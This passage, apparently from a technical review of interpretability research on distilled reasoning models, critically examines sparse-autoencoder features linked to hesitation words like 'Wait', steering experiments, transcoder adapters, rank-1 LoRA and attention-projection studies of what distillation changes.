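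The contrast between the models is partly due to the different lengths of their feature directions. At $r_k = 0.75$, the student's direction is three times as long as the base model's, so switching the feature off removes three times as much from the student's activation. The experiment also measures only the logit of "Wait", so it shows that these features help the student write that word, which a word feature would do too.

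Steering a student by adding a single feature's direction put it into an "over-thinking" mode, in which it checked its answer repeatedly, even for "What is 5-1?". Another feature produced "incisive" thinking. Asked for the next number after 16, 32 and 48, the unsteered student found 64, then doubted it, tried multiplication and derived a general formula. The steered student noted the differences of 16, checked once and answered. Baek and Tegmark suspect that this is the deductive feature, which is active around conclusions. These are individual examples, with no measurement of how often each mode appears or how it affects accuracy.

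### ReasonScore

Galichin and colleagues built their word list by comparing R1's traces with reference solutions to the same problems. They ranked words by how much more frequent they were in the traces, removed those that are common in books, and picked ten, partly by hand. Their ReasonScore then rates each feature by its activity around those words. In the formula, "near" means every position from two tokens before a reasoning word to three tokens after it, "far" means everywhere else, and $\mu_i$ is the average activation of feature $i$ there:

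$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i(\text{near})}{\sum_j \mu_j(\text{near})}\, H_i^{\,0.7} \;-\; \frac{\mu_i(\text{far})}{\sum_j \mu_j(\text{far})}.$$

$H_i$ is an entropy between 0 and 1 that measures how evenly the feature's activity is spread over the ten words. A feature equally active around just two of them has $H_i = \log 2 / \log 10 \approx 0.30$, which multiplies its first term by 0.43. A feature active around only one word has $H_i = 0$ and cannot score above zero. ReasonScore therefore excludes features that detect only the word "Wait", but it is highest for features that respond to hesitation words in general, which may or may not be related to reasoning.

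The researchers examined the 200 highest-scoring features and kept 46 that they judged to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. As a second check, they steered with each feature and asked GPT-4o to describe the effect. GPT-4o put all but five into recognisable groups such as self-correction and numerical validation.

They then tried all 46 on MATH-500, adding each feature's direction at twice its highest observed activation. Nine raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 changed it little or lowered it by up to two points, and eight lowered it by as much as four points. They ran the full evaluation on these nine and on feature 3942, which shortened responses. The table shows some of the results. Each entry gives the accuracy of a majority vote over four responses, with thousands of tokens per response in brackets.

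| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53.3 (12.4) | 93.2 (3.9) | 50.0 (7.9) |
| 61104 | 66.7 (12.0) | 95.0 (3.6) | 53.0 (7.5) |
| 4395 | 56.7 (14.7) | 95.4 (4.1) | 52.0 (8.5) |
| 16778 | 56.7 (14.1) | 94.0 (4.7) | 51.0 (9.0) |
| 3942 | 56.7 (11.1) | 93.0 (3.4) | 46.5 (6.7) |

I find the accuracy gains hard to trust. The nine features were the best of 46 on MATH-500, so their MATH-500 scores would look good even if steering did nothing. AIME and GPQA were not used to select the features, and six features beat the unsteered student on both. But all six comparisons use the same unsteered score, and on AIME a gain of 13.4 points is four problems. If the unsteered run scored a little low by chance, every feature would look helpful. Steering with random features at the same strength would have shown how much of the gain is specific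 to the selected features.

Feature 61104 also doesn't fit the account that amplifying reasoning features improves the student's performance by making it think for longer. Amplifying this feature gave the largest gain on AIME but shortened responses on all three benchmarks. Galichin and colleagues list it as an uncertainty feature, but in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, making a student less confident made it write more. Either the feature represents something other than uncertainty, or its effect on length is noise.

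The last experiment tested when these features appear. The researchers trained an autoencoder on the base model with ordinary text, then continued training it after switching the model to the student, the text to R1's traces, or both. They counted a feature as present if some direction in the new autoencoder had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. None of the 46 features were present at the start or after switching only the model. Switching only the text produced 4% of them, and switching both produced 60% or 51%, depending on the order.

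Galichin and colleagues conclude that the features emerge only with reasoning fine-tuning. The 0% for the student on ordinary text is weak evidence, because an autoencoder is unlikely to learn features for hesitation from text that contains little of it. The 4% is more informative, because in that case the base model processed the traces. But the threshold is strict. The backtracking vectors that Ward and colleagues computed from this student and its base had a similarity of 0.74, so a pair only slightly less similar would have counted as absent.

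### Features that change the probability of "Wait"

The crosscoder that Troitskii and colleagues trained on the same student and its base also has 32,768 features. For each one, they wanted the drop in the probability $M$ of "wait" when the feature's activation $f_j$ goes to zero. Attribution patching, which Venhoff and colleagues used to choose a layer, gives the estimate

$$\hat{m}_j = f_j \,\big(d_j \cdot \nabla_a M\big),$$

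which multiplies how active the feature is by how much its direction raises the probability. They averaged this over 620 traces, each cut off just before its first "wait", and kept the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

The promoting features were mostly active on "wait" and "But". The suppressing ones were more varied and included more features specific to the student. One was active on the full stop at the end of a line of reasoning, and another on final answers. This variety makes sense because "wait" competes with every other way to continue, so a feature for wrapping up will suppress it.

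The researchers steered all 100 features on a single trace, about finding three primes that add up to 100. Strengthening features that suppress "wait" delayed its next occurrence, as expected. Strengthening features that promote "wait" also delayed it slightly, instead of making it appear sooner, which the researchers attribute to steering too strongly. Steering some features produced recognisable behaviour, such as returning to the initial approach, concluding, or repeating "I don't know". One feature made the student model digress into vaguely recalled facts and the news.

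The researchers then tested four features on 100 MATH-500 problems, 81 of which the student answered correctly without steering. They steered only the first 100 tokens, because steering the whole response degraded it. The last column shows GPT-5-nano's rating, out of 100, of how well the response showed the intended behaviour.

| Feature | Effect on "wait" | Accuracy (%) | Change in median length | Judge's score |
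| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 188 | Suppresses | 84 | +28% | 83 |
| 744 | Suppresses | 81 | +39% | 58 |
| 25929 | Suppresses | 79 | +21% | 31 |
| 31748 | Promotes | 61 | +45% | 36 |

With this many problems, the first three accuracies are indistinguishable from 81%, but the fall to 61% is too large to be chance. Feature 31748 seems to be the one that makes the student digress into unrelated facts, which would explain the fall. However, the added vector was one and a half times as long as the activation, and a random vector of that length might also lower accuracy. Every feature lengthened the response, including the three that suppress "wait", so a feature's effect on that word doesn't predict how long the student reasons.

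### Searching without a word list

A search based on word lists can find only behaviour that someone has already named. In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025; not the Zhang group that trained the correctness probes) tried to avoid this by training on whole steps of a trace. They took the Qwen-1.5B student's traces on 500 MATH problems, split them at line breaks, recorded the activation at each break, and trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on those activations. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* also uses sentence-level autoencoders, to sort reasoning steps into types.

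The training needs no labels, but the labels return when it is time to choose features. GPT-5 marked each step as reflection, backtracking or other, and the researchers averaged the features most active on reflection steps into one direction $w$. At the end of every step they then removed or amplified the activation's component along it:

$$h' = h \mp \alpha\, w\,(w^{\top} h).$$

On AIME 2025 problems, the student normally wrote 90.5 reflection steps per response. Amplifying the component at $\alpha = 1.5$ raised this to 166.9, and removing it at the same strength lowered it to 58.6. The directions also worked on science and logic questions. A "confidence" direction, found by searching for features that made the next-word prediction least uncertain, cut reflection steps to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. With this direction, the student solved one fewer problem out of 30.

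These effects are large, but the main interventions were at the last layer. No later layer uses that activation, so it only determines the logits of the next word, and the whole effect has to pass through the word that opens the next step. In this experiment the features act as word boosters, whatever else they represent. The experiment does show how much a student's reasoning depends on those opening words, because changing them is enough to nearly double the amount of reflection or cut it by more than half.

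*Thinking vs. NoThinking* picks the features with the most total activation, without using a list. It trains two Top-K autoencoders on layer 13 of the Qwen-7B student, one on ordinary traces and one on responses where the student had to leave the reasoning section empty. In the autoencoder trained on ordinary traces, feature 4416 supplies 82% to 100% of the hundred strongest activations, and its activation stays between 73 and 75 on easy, medium and hard problems. The paper interprets this feature as a monitor of reasoning because it responds to phrases like "Wait, let's see" and to trial calculations.

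When the researchers suppressed the three largest features one at a time, the student's responses became two to five and a half times as long and more repetitive, and hardly any ended with a properly formatted answer. Phrases like "wait" and "let me" rose by 34 per thousand tokens with one feature suppressed and fell by 19 with another. The paper attributes these effects to fragile coordination among reasoning features. A simpler explanation is that the most active features carry much of the signal that every later layer needs, so removing them breaks the model in general. The paper doesn't report a control that suppresses equally active features with no link to reasoning, which would distinguish between the two explanations.

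### Why sparsity favours a stable cue

Ma and colleagues argue that the training method itself pushes features towards words. Suppose that an activation during reasoning is

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g,$$

where $v_1$ is a cue that appears in every trace, such as "wait", and $g$ is everything that differs between one piece of reasoning and another. The variation $g$ is random and spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions, with an average squared length of 1. Now give the autoencoder an ideal dictionary that contains all $k$ directions and let it choose the feature activations $z$ that minimise the squared error plus $\lambda \sum_i |z_i|$. The best choice moves every component towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and sets it to zero if it is smaller than that.

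The cue is one large component, so it survives. The variation consists of many small ones, and most of them vanish. The theorem bounds how much of its squared length remains:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=2}^{k} z_i^2\Big] \;\le\; b^2 \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}.$$

When $a = b = 1$, the cue and the variation start out equally large. With 100 directions of variation and $\lambda = 0.4$, the cue comes out as 0.8 and so keeps 64% of its squared length. Each component of the variation has a standard deviation of 0.1 and must exceed 0.2 in magnitude to register, so about 95% of them disappear. The variation keeps at most 5.4% of its squared length according to the bound, and the exact figure is 1.2%. A similar theorem covers Top-K autoencoders.

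The mathematics is sound, but it shows that sparsity favours whatever is stable, which is a word here only because the example defines it that way. If every backtrack shared an internal state such as "the last result looks wrong", that state would also be a single direction, and an autoencoder would keep it just as readily. The theorem explains why no feature would capture reasoning if reasoning has no common core. Whether it has one has to be tested empirically, and Ma and colleagues present the theorem only as motivation for their experiments.

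### Inserting words and rewriting traces

They call a feature a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria. It must be reliably active on reasoning and much less active on other text. It must not activate on phrases that are common in traces when those phrases appear in text without reasoning. And it must stay active when someone rewrites the reasoning in a different style without changing its logic.

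Only two of the experiments' 22 configurations use a distilled student. Both use R1-Distill-Llama-8B at layer 19 with the autoencoder from Galichin and colleagues, one with mathematical traces (the s1K dataset) and the other with traces on general questions. Twelve configurations use instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models, and six use either Llama-3.1-8B or one of two Gemma 2 models. The remaining two appear to repeat one Gemma 3 configuration with other ways of ranking the features.

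In each configuration they took the 100 features with the highest Cohen's $d$. For each feature they found the tokens that activated it most, inserted a few of them into 64-token passages of web text, and used Cohen's $d$ again to measure how much its activation rose. They tried eight ways of inserting the tokens and kept the strongest effect. The table shows how many of the 100 features fall into each range of effect size for the student and for its base model.

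| Model and traces | Large ($d \ge 0.8$) | Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | Small (0.2 to 0.5) | Negligible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student, mathematics | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| Student, general | 25 | 14 | 20 | 41 |
| Base model, mathematics | 37 | 18 | 28 | 17 |
| Base model, general | 26 | 17 | 24 | 33 |

The paper's main figure, that a few inserted tokens activate 45% to 90% of candidates, covers the 14 main configurations and adds up the first three columns. This is a generous count because it includes small effects. If the distributions are bell-shaped, an effect of 0.2 means that a passage with inserted tokens has a higher activation than one without them 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For an effect of 0.8, it is 71% of the time. Counting only large effects, the student's share is 46% on mathematics and 25% on general questions.

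Still, the mathematical result is damaging because inserting about three tokens raised the student's candidate features more than real reasoning did. Compared with web text, the average increase was 0.90 for the tokens and 0.68 for reasoning. On general questions, reasoning had the larger effect, at 0.78 compared with 0.52 for the tokens.

The base model's results are another problem for selecting features by contrast. Its candidate features separate reasoning from web text better than the student's do, with an average $d$ of 0.85 on mathematics and 1.02 on general questions, even though the base model doesn't reason at length. The layers and autoencoders differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. But a large contrast evidently shows only that a feature responds to the text of a trace, not that it helps produce one.

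Up to 20 features per configuration that passed the insertion test went on to a second test. Gemini 3 Pro took text that activated a feature and produced a hypothesis about what the feature detects. It then wrote passages that fit the hypothesis but contained no reasoning, and paraphrases of the reasoning that had activated the feature. A passage without reasoning counted against the feature if its activation reached half of the feature's highest activation on reasoning text. A paraphrase counted against the feature if its activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The process ran for up to ten rounds, stopping early if it found three counterexamples of each kind.

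None of the 248 features in the main experiments, including 40 from the student, passed the checks. For the student's mathematical features, Gemini was highly confident in only 14 of the 20 verdicts, the lowest share in the main results. Most of the features seemed to detect openings such as "Let's break down" or a formal academic tone. A general reasoning feature should appear among the top 100 features for both mathematics and general questions, but in the Gemma 3 models these two lists had only 11 to 32 features in common.

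### Whether the criteria are too strict

Some of the paraphrases removed parts of the reasoning process along with the original wording. In an example from a Gemma model, the original text is a first-person solution to a problem about stickers, in which the narrator decides to subtract. The paraphrase keeps the logic but leaves out the decision, stating only that subtracting gives the answer. A feature for planning the next step should switch off on the paraphrase, and the test would count that as a failure. Backtracking features are even more likely to fail this way, because a paraphrase that keeps only the logical content may well omit the mistake and its correction.

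The false positives have the opposite problem. One passage explains how to pack china, including wrapping the plates separately and cushioning the cups first. The test counts this as text without reasoning, although it is a plan with a goal and ordered steps. A feature that represents planning of any kind would fail the test because it is too general, not because it detects words.

Passages of 64 tokens are also short for testing a feature that depends on the problem or on an earlier error. Up to 50 attempts of each kind is a lot when only three need to succeed, although three quarters of the features for which the paper reports the number of rounds failed within two.

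The paper's main gap is the lack of a positive control, which would put features with well-established interpretations through the same procedure. Those features might fail too. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) found that features in Top-K autoencoders, especially rare ones, often stop activating when someone paraphrases the text. The student's autoencoder is not Top-K, so the finding may not apply to it, but it suggests that a feature can fail a paraphrase test because of the autoencoder, even when its interpretation is correct.

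The criteria can be met, however. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) trained autoencoders on whole chunks of text and looked for features for several reasoning relations. When cue words such as "wait" were removed, one autoencoder's backtracking feature still detected 66% of backtracking passages, while features from autoencoders trained on single tokens detected under 5%. This supports the criticism of token-level features, the kind studied by Baek and Tegmark, Galichin and colleagues, and Troitskii and colleagues. It also means that the activations still contain some information about backtracking after the cue words are removed.

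In their March 2026 paper, Galichin and colleagues do not respond to the criticism, but they concede that their word list may miss kinds of reasoning and that 154 of their 200 candidates were too ambiguous to classify. They could fairly object that Ma and colleagues chose features by contrast and not by ReasonScore, so the student's 100 candidates may include few of the 46 that Galichin and colleagues verified. They could also point to their steering results. Ma and colleagues' general answer to that argument is that a feature for "wait" makes a model write "wait", and the model may then re-check its work even if the feature does not represent re-checking. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, agrees that a useful feature does not necessarily reveal what the model computes.

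The steering test by Ma and colleagues does not settle the dispute. They amplified three features in Gemma-3-12B, which is not a student model, and described the effect as minimal changes or degradations. But accuracy on GPQA fell from 37.9% to as low as 13.6%, which is a large drop.

### Checks for a claimed reasoning feature

None of the student features described here has passed all the tests below, and nobody has tried to run the full set on most of these features. The table uses backtracking as the example.

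| Test | If the feature detects words | If it tracks backtracking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insert its strongest tokens into ordinary text | Becomes strongly active | Changes little |
| Delete the hesitation words from real backtracks | Goes quiet | Stays active |
| Compare a "Wait" that backtracks with one that continues the same thought | Responds equally | Responds differently |
| Rewrite a trace in another style, keeping the mistake and the correction | Often goes quiet | Stays active |
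| Switch it off in an unsteered student | Fewer hesitation words, but similar re-checking in other words | Less re-checking of every kind |

The first four tests examine what the feature detects. They should also be run on a well-understood feature to show that passing is possible. A person or a different model should check that the paraphrases still contain the backtrack, rather than the model that wrote them. The last test examines what the student uses, and it should compare the candidate with other features that are equally active at the same positions. If the claim includes better accuracy, the feature should be scored on different problems from those used to pick it.

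## Isolating what distillation changed inside the network

A student and its base model have weights of the same shape, so subtracting one set from the other is easy. The result is billions of small differences across the whole network, which no one can interpret directly. Researchers have made the change interpretable in two ways. One approximates the difference between an existing student and its base model with sparse features, and the other repeats the training while allowing only a tiny change to the weights. Evidence from both methods points mainly to the MLP layers. A rival hypothesis places reasoning in one matrix of the attention layers, but much of the disagreement comes from researchers asking different questions about the weights.

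### Building a transcoder adapter

A transcoder is a sparse network that learns to imitate an MLP layer, predicting the layer's output from its input. Hu and colleagues gave it a smaller job. Their transcoder adapter predicts only the difference between the student's MLP output and the base model's. At layer $\ell$, it computes

$$T_\ell(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}},$$

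so each feature has one direction that activates it and another that it adds to the residual stream. The main experiments compare Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its student, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, using 8,192 features in each of the 28 layers.

The adapter runs inside a replacement model, which combines the student's attention layers with the base model's MLP layers:

$$\hat h'_\ell = \hat h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{\text{student}}_\ell(\hat h_{\ell-1}), \qquad \hat h_\ell = \hat h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}^{\text{base}}_\ell(\hat h'_\ell) + T_\ell(\hat h'_\ell).$$

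This would be the student if $T_\ell$ matched the difference exactly, and the MLP-swapped model (the student with the base model's MLP layers) if $T_\ell$ were always zero. Every adapter feature describes part of the change by construction, whereas researchers have to sort crosscoder features by model afterwards. The change a feature describes may still be trivial, such as a slight rescaling of the same output.

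Training adjusts only the adapter. One loss penalises differences between the replacement model's next-token predictions and the student's, and another penalises differences between their hidden states. Two bridging losses penalise any change in the final prediction when the hidden state from one model at a random layer is run through the remaining layers of the other. This keeps the adapter's output usable by the student's own later layers. A penalty on feature activity keeps the features sparse.

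### How closely the adapter matches the student

The table shows how often each model's most likely next token differs from the student's, over five million tokens of the student's text.

| Model | Attention layers | MLP layers | Next-token error (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | Base | Base | 39.2 |
| MLP-swapped model | Student | Base | 28.5 |
| Sparsest adapter | Student | Base plus adapter | 13.6 |
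| Densest adapter | Student | Base plus adapter | 9.2 |
| Fine-tuned MLPs | Student | Base, retrained to match the student | 8.5 |

The base model already agrees with the student on about 61% of tokens, because many tokens are easy to predict. The last row is a practical limit for the adapters. The team trained both the adapters and the fine-tuned MLPs on traces from QwQ-32B, while the student learned from R1, so even ordinary fine-tuning left an error of 8.5%. The adapters come close to that error with an average of 0.1 to 10 active features per token, compared with 20 to 200 for typical transcoders. The change in the MLP layers is therefore much simpler to describe than the layers themselves.

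The MLP-swapped model hardly reasons. Across four benchmarks (AIME 2025, AMC 2023, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond), it averages 29.4% accuracy and 1,237 tokens per response. Adding example solutions to the prompt lowered its accuracy, and refitting its normalisation parameters made almost no difference. Changes outside the MLP layers are therefore not enough to make this student reason.

However, the swap also damages the network. The team had to cut off 31.6% of the MLP-swapped model's responses because they had become repetitive, compared with 0.2% of the student's. The student's attention layers developed alongside different MLP layers, so some of the failure probably comes from the mismatch. A small set of adapter features that respond to the prompt's formatting repairs part of the damage, bringing average accuracy to 46.5% with responses of about 1,500 tokens. The full adapter reaches 55.2%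 with responses of 7,216 tokens. Roughly two thirds of the accuracy that the adapter adds to the MLP-swapped model therefore comes without long reasoning.

### What kinds of features the adapter learned

For the rest of the analysis, Hu and colleagues used an adapter with an average of 1.4 active features per token. GPT-5-mini labelled about 48% of the adapter's features as general language, such as punctuation and common words. Another 37% responded to technical content in mathematics, science or code, and 9% were related to reasoning. The rubric counts words like "therefore" as general language, so the 9% covers the distinctive style of reasoning models and not logical inference in general. GPT-5-mini also labelled about 3% of ordinary MLP neurons as related to reasoning, in both the base model and the student.

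Surprisingly, nearly half of the features look like those of any language model. Some may be correcting a difference in scale. He and Cao (2025), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, compared the singular values of the students' weight matrices with those of their base models. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. In the 7B student's MLP matrices, they are almost uniformly about 1.6% smaller than in the base model. An adapter might need many generic features to reproduce a small shrinkage like this, and those features would have little to do with reasoning.

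Hu and colleagues also added each class of features to the formatting features alone and removed each class from the full adapter. The table gives the changes averaged over the four benchmarks.

| Class | Features | Accuracy when added (points) | Tokens when added | Accuracy when removed (points) | Tokens when removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning | 16,200 | +3.1 | +2,729 | −2.9 | −4,422 |
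| Domain | 64,500 | +1.3 | +283 | −1.7 | −1,186 |
| General language | 84,700 | +2.0 | +898 | −2.7 | −2,240 |

Removing the reasoning features shortens responses by 61%, far more than removing the domain or language features. The researchers emphasise the ratio of tokens saved to accuracy lost, which is about 1,500 tokens per point for reasoning features, 700 for domain features and 850 for language features. By that measure, domain and language features matter more for accuracy than for length. But removing the reasoning features still lowers accuracy the most, even though they are the smallest class, and the gaps in accuracy between the classes are small, between 0.2 and 1.8 points.

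### Why the model writes "Wait" after a correct answer

One problem from AIME 2025 asks for the sum of all whole-number bases $b > 9$ in which 17 divides 97. In base $b$, these numerals mean $b + 7$ and $9b + 7$. Since

$$9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) - 56,$$

$b + 7$ divides $9b + 7$ exactly when it divides 56. Since $b + 7$ must also be greater than 16, it is either 28 or 56. The bases are therefore 21 and 49, and their sum is 70.

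After about 1,100 tokens, the replacement model reached this conclusion and stated the sum correctly. Its most likely next token was "Wait".

Hu and colleagues traced this prediction with an attribution graph. Its nodes are the embeddings of the tokens so far, the active adapter features, and the scores for the next token. Its edges are gradient-based estimates of how much one node contributes to another. Contributions can pass through the base model's MLP layers, but those layers have no nodes in the graph.

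The largest contributions to "Wait" come from hesitation output features, which directly promote words such as "Wait". Very few other adapter features feed into these, and those that do are mainly template features, which are active only on formatting tokens in the prompt, such as the tag that opens the reasoning. The remaining contributions to the hesitation features come directly from token embeddings. Earlier hesitation words in the trace also raise the score for "Wait", which fits the base model's tendency to continue earlier patterns.

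The graph has no adapter feature that checks the answer or expresses uncertainty, and the token "70" contributes almost nothing. Graphs look similar for a "Wait" in the middle of the reasoning and for one where the model notices a typo in the question. The researchers conclude that the changes behind "Wait" trigger hesitation reflexively, in response to representations the base model already had.

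Only attention can carry a template feature's effect to a word a thousand tokens later, so the hesitation circuit runs through the student's attention layers, which the adapter doesn't cover.

### Removing and adding the hesitation features

To test the circuit beyond single graphs, the team collected every feature of the two kinds. They classed 4,812 as hesitation output features because "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" was among the ten tokens each promoted most, and 811 as template features because at least 80% of each one's strongest activations were at one fixed position in the prompt's formatting. Together these 5,623 features make up about 2.5% of the adapter.

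| Model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens | Response length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full adapter | 5.5 | Full |
| Full adapter without both kinds | 0.5 | About half |
| MLP-swapped model plus template features | 0.2 | Little change |
| MLP-swapped model plus hesitation output features | 1.5 | Little change |
| MLP-swapped model plus both kinds | 5.5 | About three quarters of full |

The fall from 5.5 to 0.5 is partly expected, because the researchers chose most of these features for promoting hesitation words. The change in length is more informative. The two kinds of features also have a much larger effect together than either has alone, which supports the connection in the graph. As a control, the team changed 50,000 random features and saw smaller effects. But random features may seldom be active just before a "Wait", so features that are equally active at those positions would be a fairer comparison.

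Removing the 5,623 features left accuracy unchanged on MATH-500, AMC 2023 and GPQA Diamond, but lowered it on AIME 2025 from 26% to 20%, or about two problems out of 30. On AMC, average output length fell from about 7,200 tokens to 3,200. This pattern fits Kang and colleagues' earlier finding that most re-checks leave the answer unchanged.

All of these results come from the replacement model. To test the student itself, the researchers added a negated copy of the selected features. They used half strength because full strength made the text incoherent. Responses again became shorter, and accuracy fell somewhat more than before. The circuit therefore seems to exist in the student, although this intervention is cruder than removing the features from the adapter.

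### What the missing verification feature can establish

The graphs are evidence that, in the traces the team examined, the MLP changes that promote "Wait" don't depend on another MLP change that checks the answer. They don't establish that the student writes "Wait" without checking.

Suppose the base model's MLP layers already compute a number $c$ that is high when 21 and 49 satisfy the question, and a hesitation output feature is more active when $c$ is low. The student would then hesitate because of a check. But $c$ would have no node in the graph. Its effect would appear as edges running directly from the tokens of the question and the two bases to the hesitation feature, and a reflex triggered by the same tokens could produce the same graph. The weak contribution from "70" is evidence against a check that uses the final sum, but the model could check the two bases without that token.

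The graph also has no nodes for the student's attention layers, so it would not show an attention head that learned during distillation to compare a proposed answer with the conditions in the question. Hu and colleagues acknowledge both gaps. The confidence direction that Cheng and colleagues found in the 32B student could therefore still influence hesitation if its signal comes from attention or from computation the base model already had.

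The adapter might also have missed a verification feature, because it doesn't reproduce the student perfectly and the sparsity penalty discourages features that are seldom useful. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that many transcoder features closely match single neurons in the original MLP layer, while the others vary much more between training runs. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, only about 20,000 of a transcoder's 256,000 features had a close match in a second run. They tested ordinary transcoders, and an adapter may be more stable, but a feature's absence from one trained adapter is still weaker evidence than its absence from several. The removal experiments depend less on any individual feature because they change thousands at once.

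### Reasoning from a rank-1 change

The second approach limits the change before training begins. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains only a small addition to it. At rank 1, the addition is the product of two vectors, so the matrix's output becomes

$$W'x = Wx + b\,(a^{\top}x).$$

The dot product $a^{\top}x$ of the vector $a$ with the input $x$ sets how much of the fixed direction $b$ the matrix adds to its output. If the dot product is zero, the matrix gives the same output as before training.

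Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained such an adapter for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 R1 traces. It modifies three MLP matrices and four attention matrices in each of the model's 64 layers, using one number per matrix for each token. The whole change therefore passes through 448 numbers per token, 192 in MLP layers and 256 in attention layers. The adapter has less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model. The researchers compared it with full fine-tuning, which can change every weight.

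| Benchmark | Before training (%) | Rank-1 LoRA (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) | Gap recovered (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 73 |
| MATH-500 | 83.4 | 91.0 | 92.2 | 86 |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0 | 58.1 | 59.1 | 90 |

The AIME scores correspond to 7, 15 and 18 problems out of 30, so one more or one fewer correct answer would change the share of the gap recovered by about nine percentage points. Still, the result shows that a very small change to the model can produce much of the improvement in accuracy. The starting model already scored 83.4% on MATH-500, so the adapter didn't have to supply its mathematical ability.

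The 448 signals are about as easy to interpret as ordinary neurons. One responds consistently to "Wait", another to single-letter variables and exponents, and a third to the numbering of positions in molecules. A language model judged 22% of them to have a single clear meaning. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on all 448 signals, and 62% of its roughly 2,000 features met the same standard. Many of these features concern mathematical symbols, numbers and formatting, a mix similar to the transcoder adapter's.

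To find out which signals mattered, the team switched off all the attention parts of the adapter, then all the MLP parts. The table shows how much of the improvement from the adapter remained.

| Benchmark | Attention parts off (%) | MLP parts off (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 50 | −38 |
| MATH-500 | 87 | 13 |
| GPQA Diamond | 28 | 17 |

Removing the adapter's MLP parts hurt performance more than removing its attention parts on every benchmark. On AIME, it left the model worse than it had been before any training. But on GPQA, removing the attention parts hurt almost as much, so this adapter needs them too. The two sets of parts were also trained together, so removing one may leave the other making adjustments that no longer fit. Among the individual parts, those on the MLP layers' gate matrices had the largest average effect on the model's predictions.

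Ward and colleagues also tried steering with the adapter's directions, but the results were inconclusive because the directions had noticeable effects only at more than 50 times their normal activation. At that strength, the model tended to backtrack and write "Wait". A disturbance that large could cause hesitation whatever the direction represents, since even random noise made the Llama student hesitate more often. The interpretations of individual signals are therefore based on what activates them and have not been confirmed causally.

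Unlike the transcoder adapter, this experiment identifies a small change that is enough to produce reasoning behaviour in a newly trained student. DeepSeek trained its students on far more data and without a rank-1 restriction, and may have changed them in other ways.

### The case for the attention output matrix

*Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?* (Shao and Wu, 2025) proposes that reasoning depends mainly on the attention output projection, the matrix that combines the results of a layer's attention heads and writes them to the residual stream.

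The first is that the output projection usually changes most during distillation. They measured the size of the weight difference for each kind of matrix in the R1 students. The output projection had the largest difference in the 7B, 8B, 14B, 32B and 70B students, and the second largest in the 1.5B student. In the 14B and 32B students, its difference was at least twice as large as that of any other kind.

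They also copied parts of the 1.5B student into its base model without further training, and tested the resulting models on the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

| Parts taken from the student | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 6.7 | 2,421 |
| Attention output projection | 20.0 | 5,418 |
| Other attention matrices | 0.0 | 2,058 |
| MLP layers | 0.0 | 15,532 |
| Everything (student) | 23.3 | 11,892 |

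Copying the output projection raised the number of problems solved from two to six, close to the student's seven, while copying the MLP layers produced nonsense. The first result is striking for a model assembled from two others, though the numbers are small.

In the third test, Shao and Wu fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning traces while freezing most of its weights. When they trained only the embeddings, the final output layer and the normalisation parameters, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 83.6% to 75.6%. When they also trained the output projection, accuracy rose to 89.0%, compared with 90.6% for full fine-tuning. This second model matched full fine-tuning on AIME 2024, at 36.7%. On GPQA Diamond it scored 52.0%, only about a third of the way from the starting model's 48.5% to the fully trained model's 59.1%.

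### Why the studies disagree

The size of a weight change is a poor guide to its importance. He and Cao found that distillation multiplied the singular values of the output projection by an almost constant factor, between 1.36 and 1.41 in the four students they measured. The factor for the other matrices was between 0.95 and 1.00. Multiplying a matrix by 1.4 produces a difference 40% as large as the matrix itself, even though every output keeps its direction. This rescaling could account for much of the large difference that Shao and Wu measured. It probably doesn't account for all of it, because they found two peaks in the distribution of relative weight changes, and a uniform factor would only move a single peak.

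The rescaling may still affect behaviour. He and Cao suggest that it encourages longer reasoning by making a student less likely to stop when uncertain. This would fit Shao and Wu's finding that copying the output projection between larger models, of about 7B parameters, lengthened responses without noticeably improving accuracy on hard problems. Multiplying the base model's own output projection by 1.4 would test whether the scale alone lengthens responses.

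That failure at 7B also removes most of the conflict with Hu and colleagues. Their MLP-swapped model has all the student's attention weights, including the output projection, as well as its normalisation parameters and embeddings, and it still doesn't reason. Shao and Wu attribute their own failure to mismatched normalisation parameters, but Hu and colleagues' model fails even with the student's normalisation parameters. At this size, both groups found that the student's output projection is not enough without its MLP changes.

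It is less clear whether the MLP changes work without the attention changes. Hu and colleagues did not test the 7B student's MLP layers in the base model with the base model's own attention layers. Shao and Wu found that this kind of swap produced nonsense in the 1.5B model. The MLP and attention changes may depend on each other equally, in which case reasoning would not be located in either one alone.

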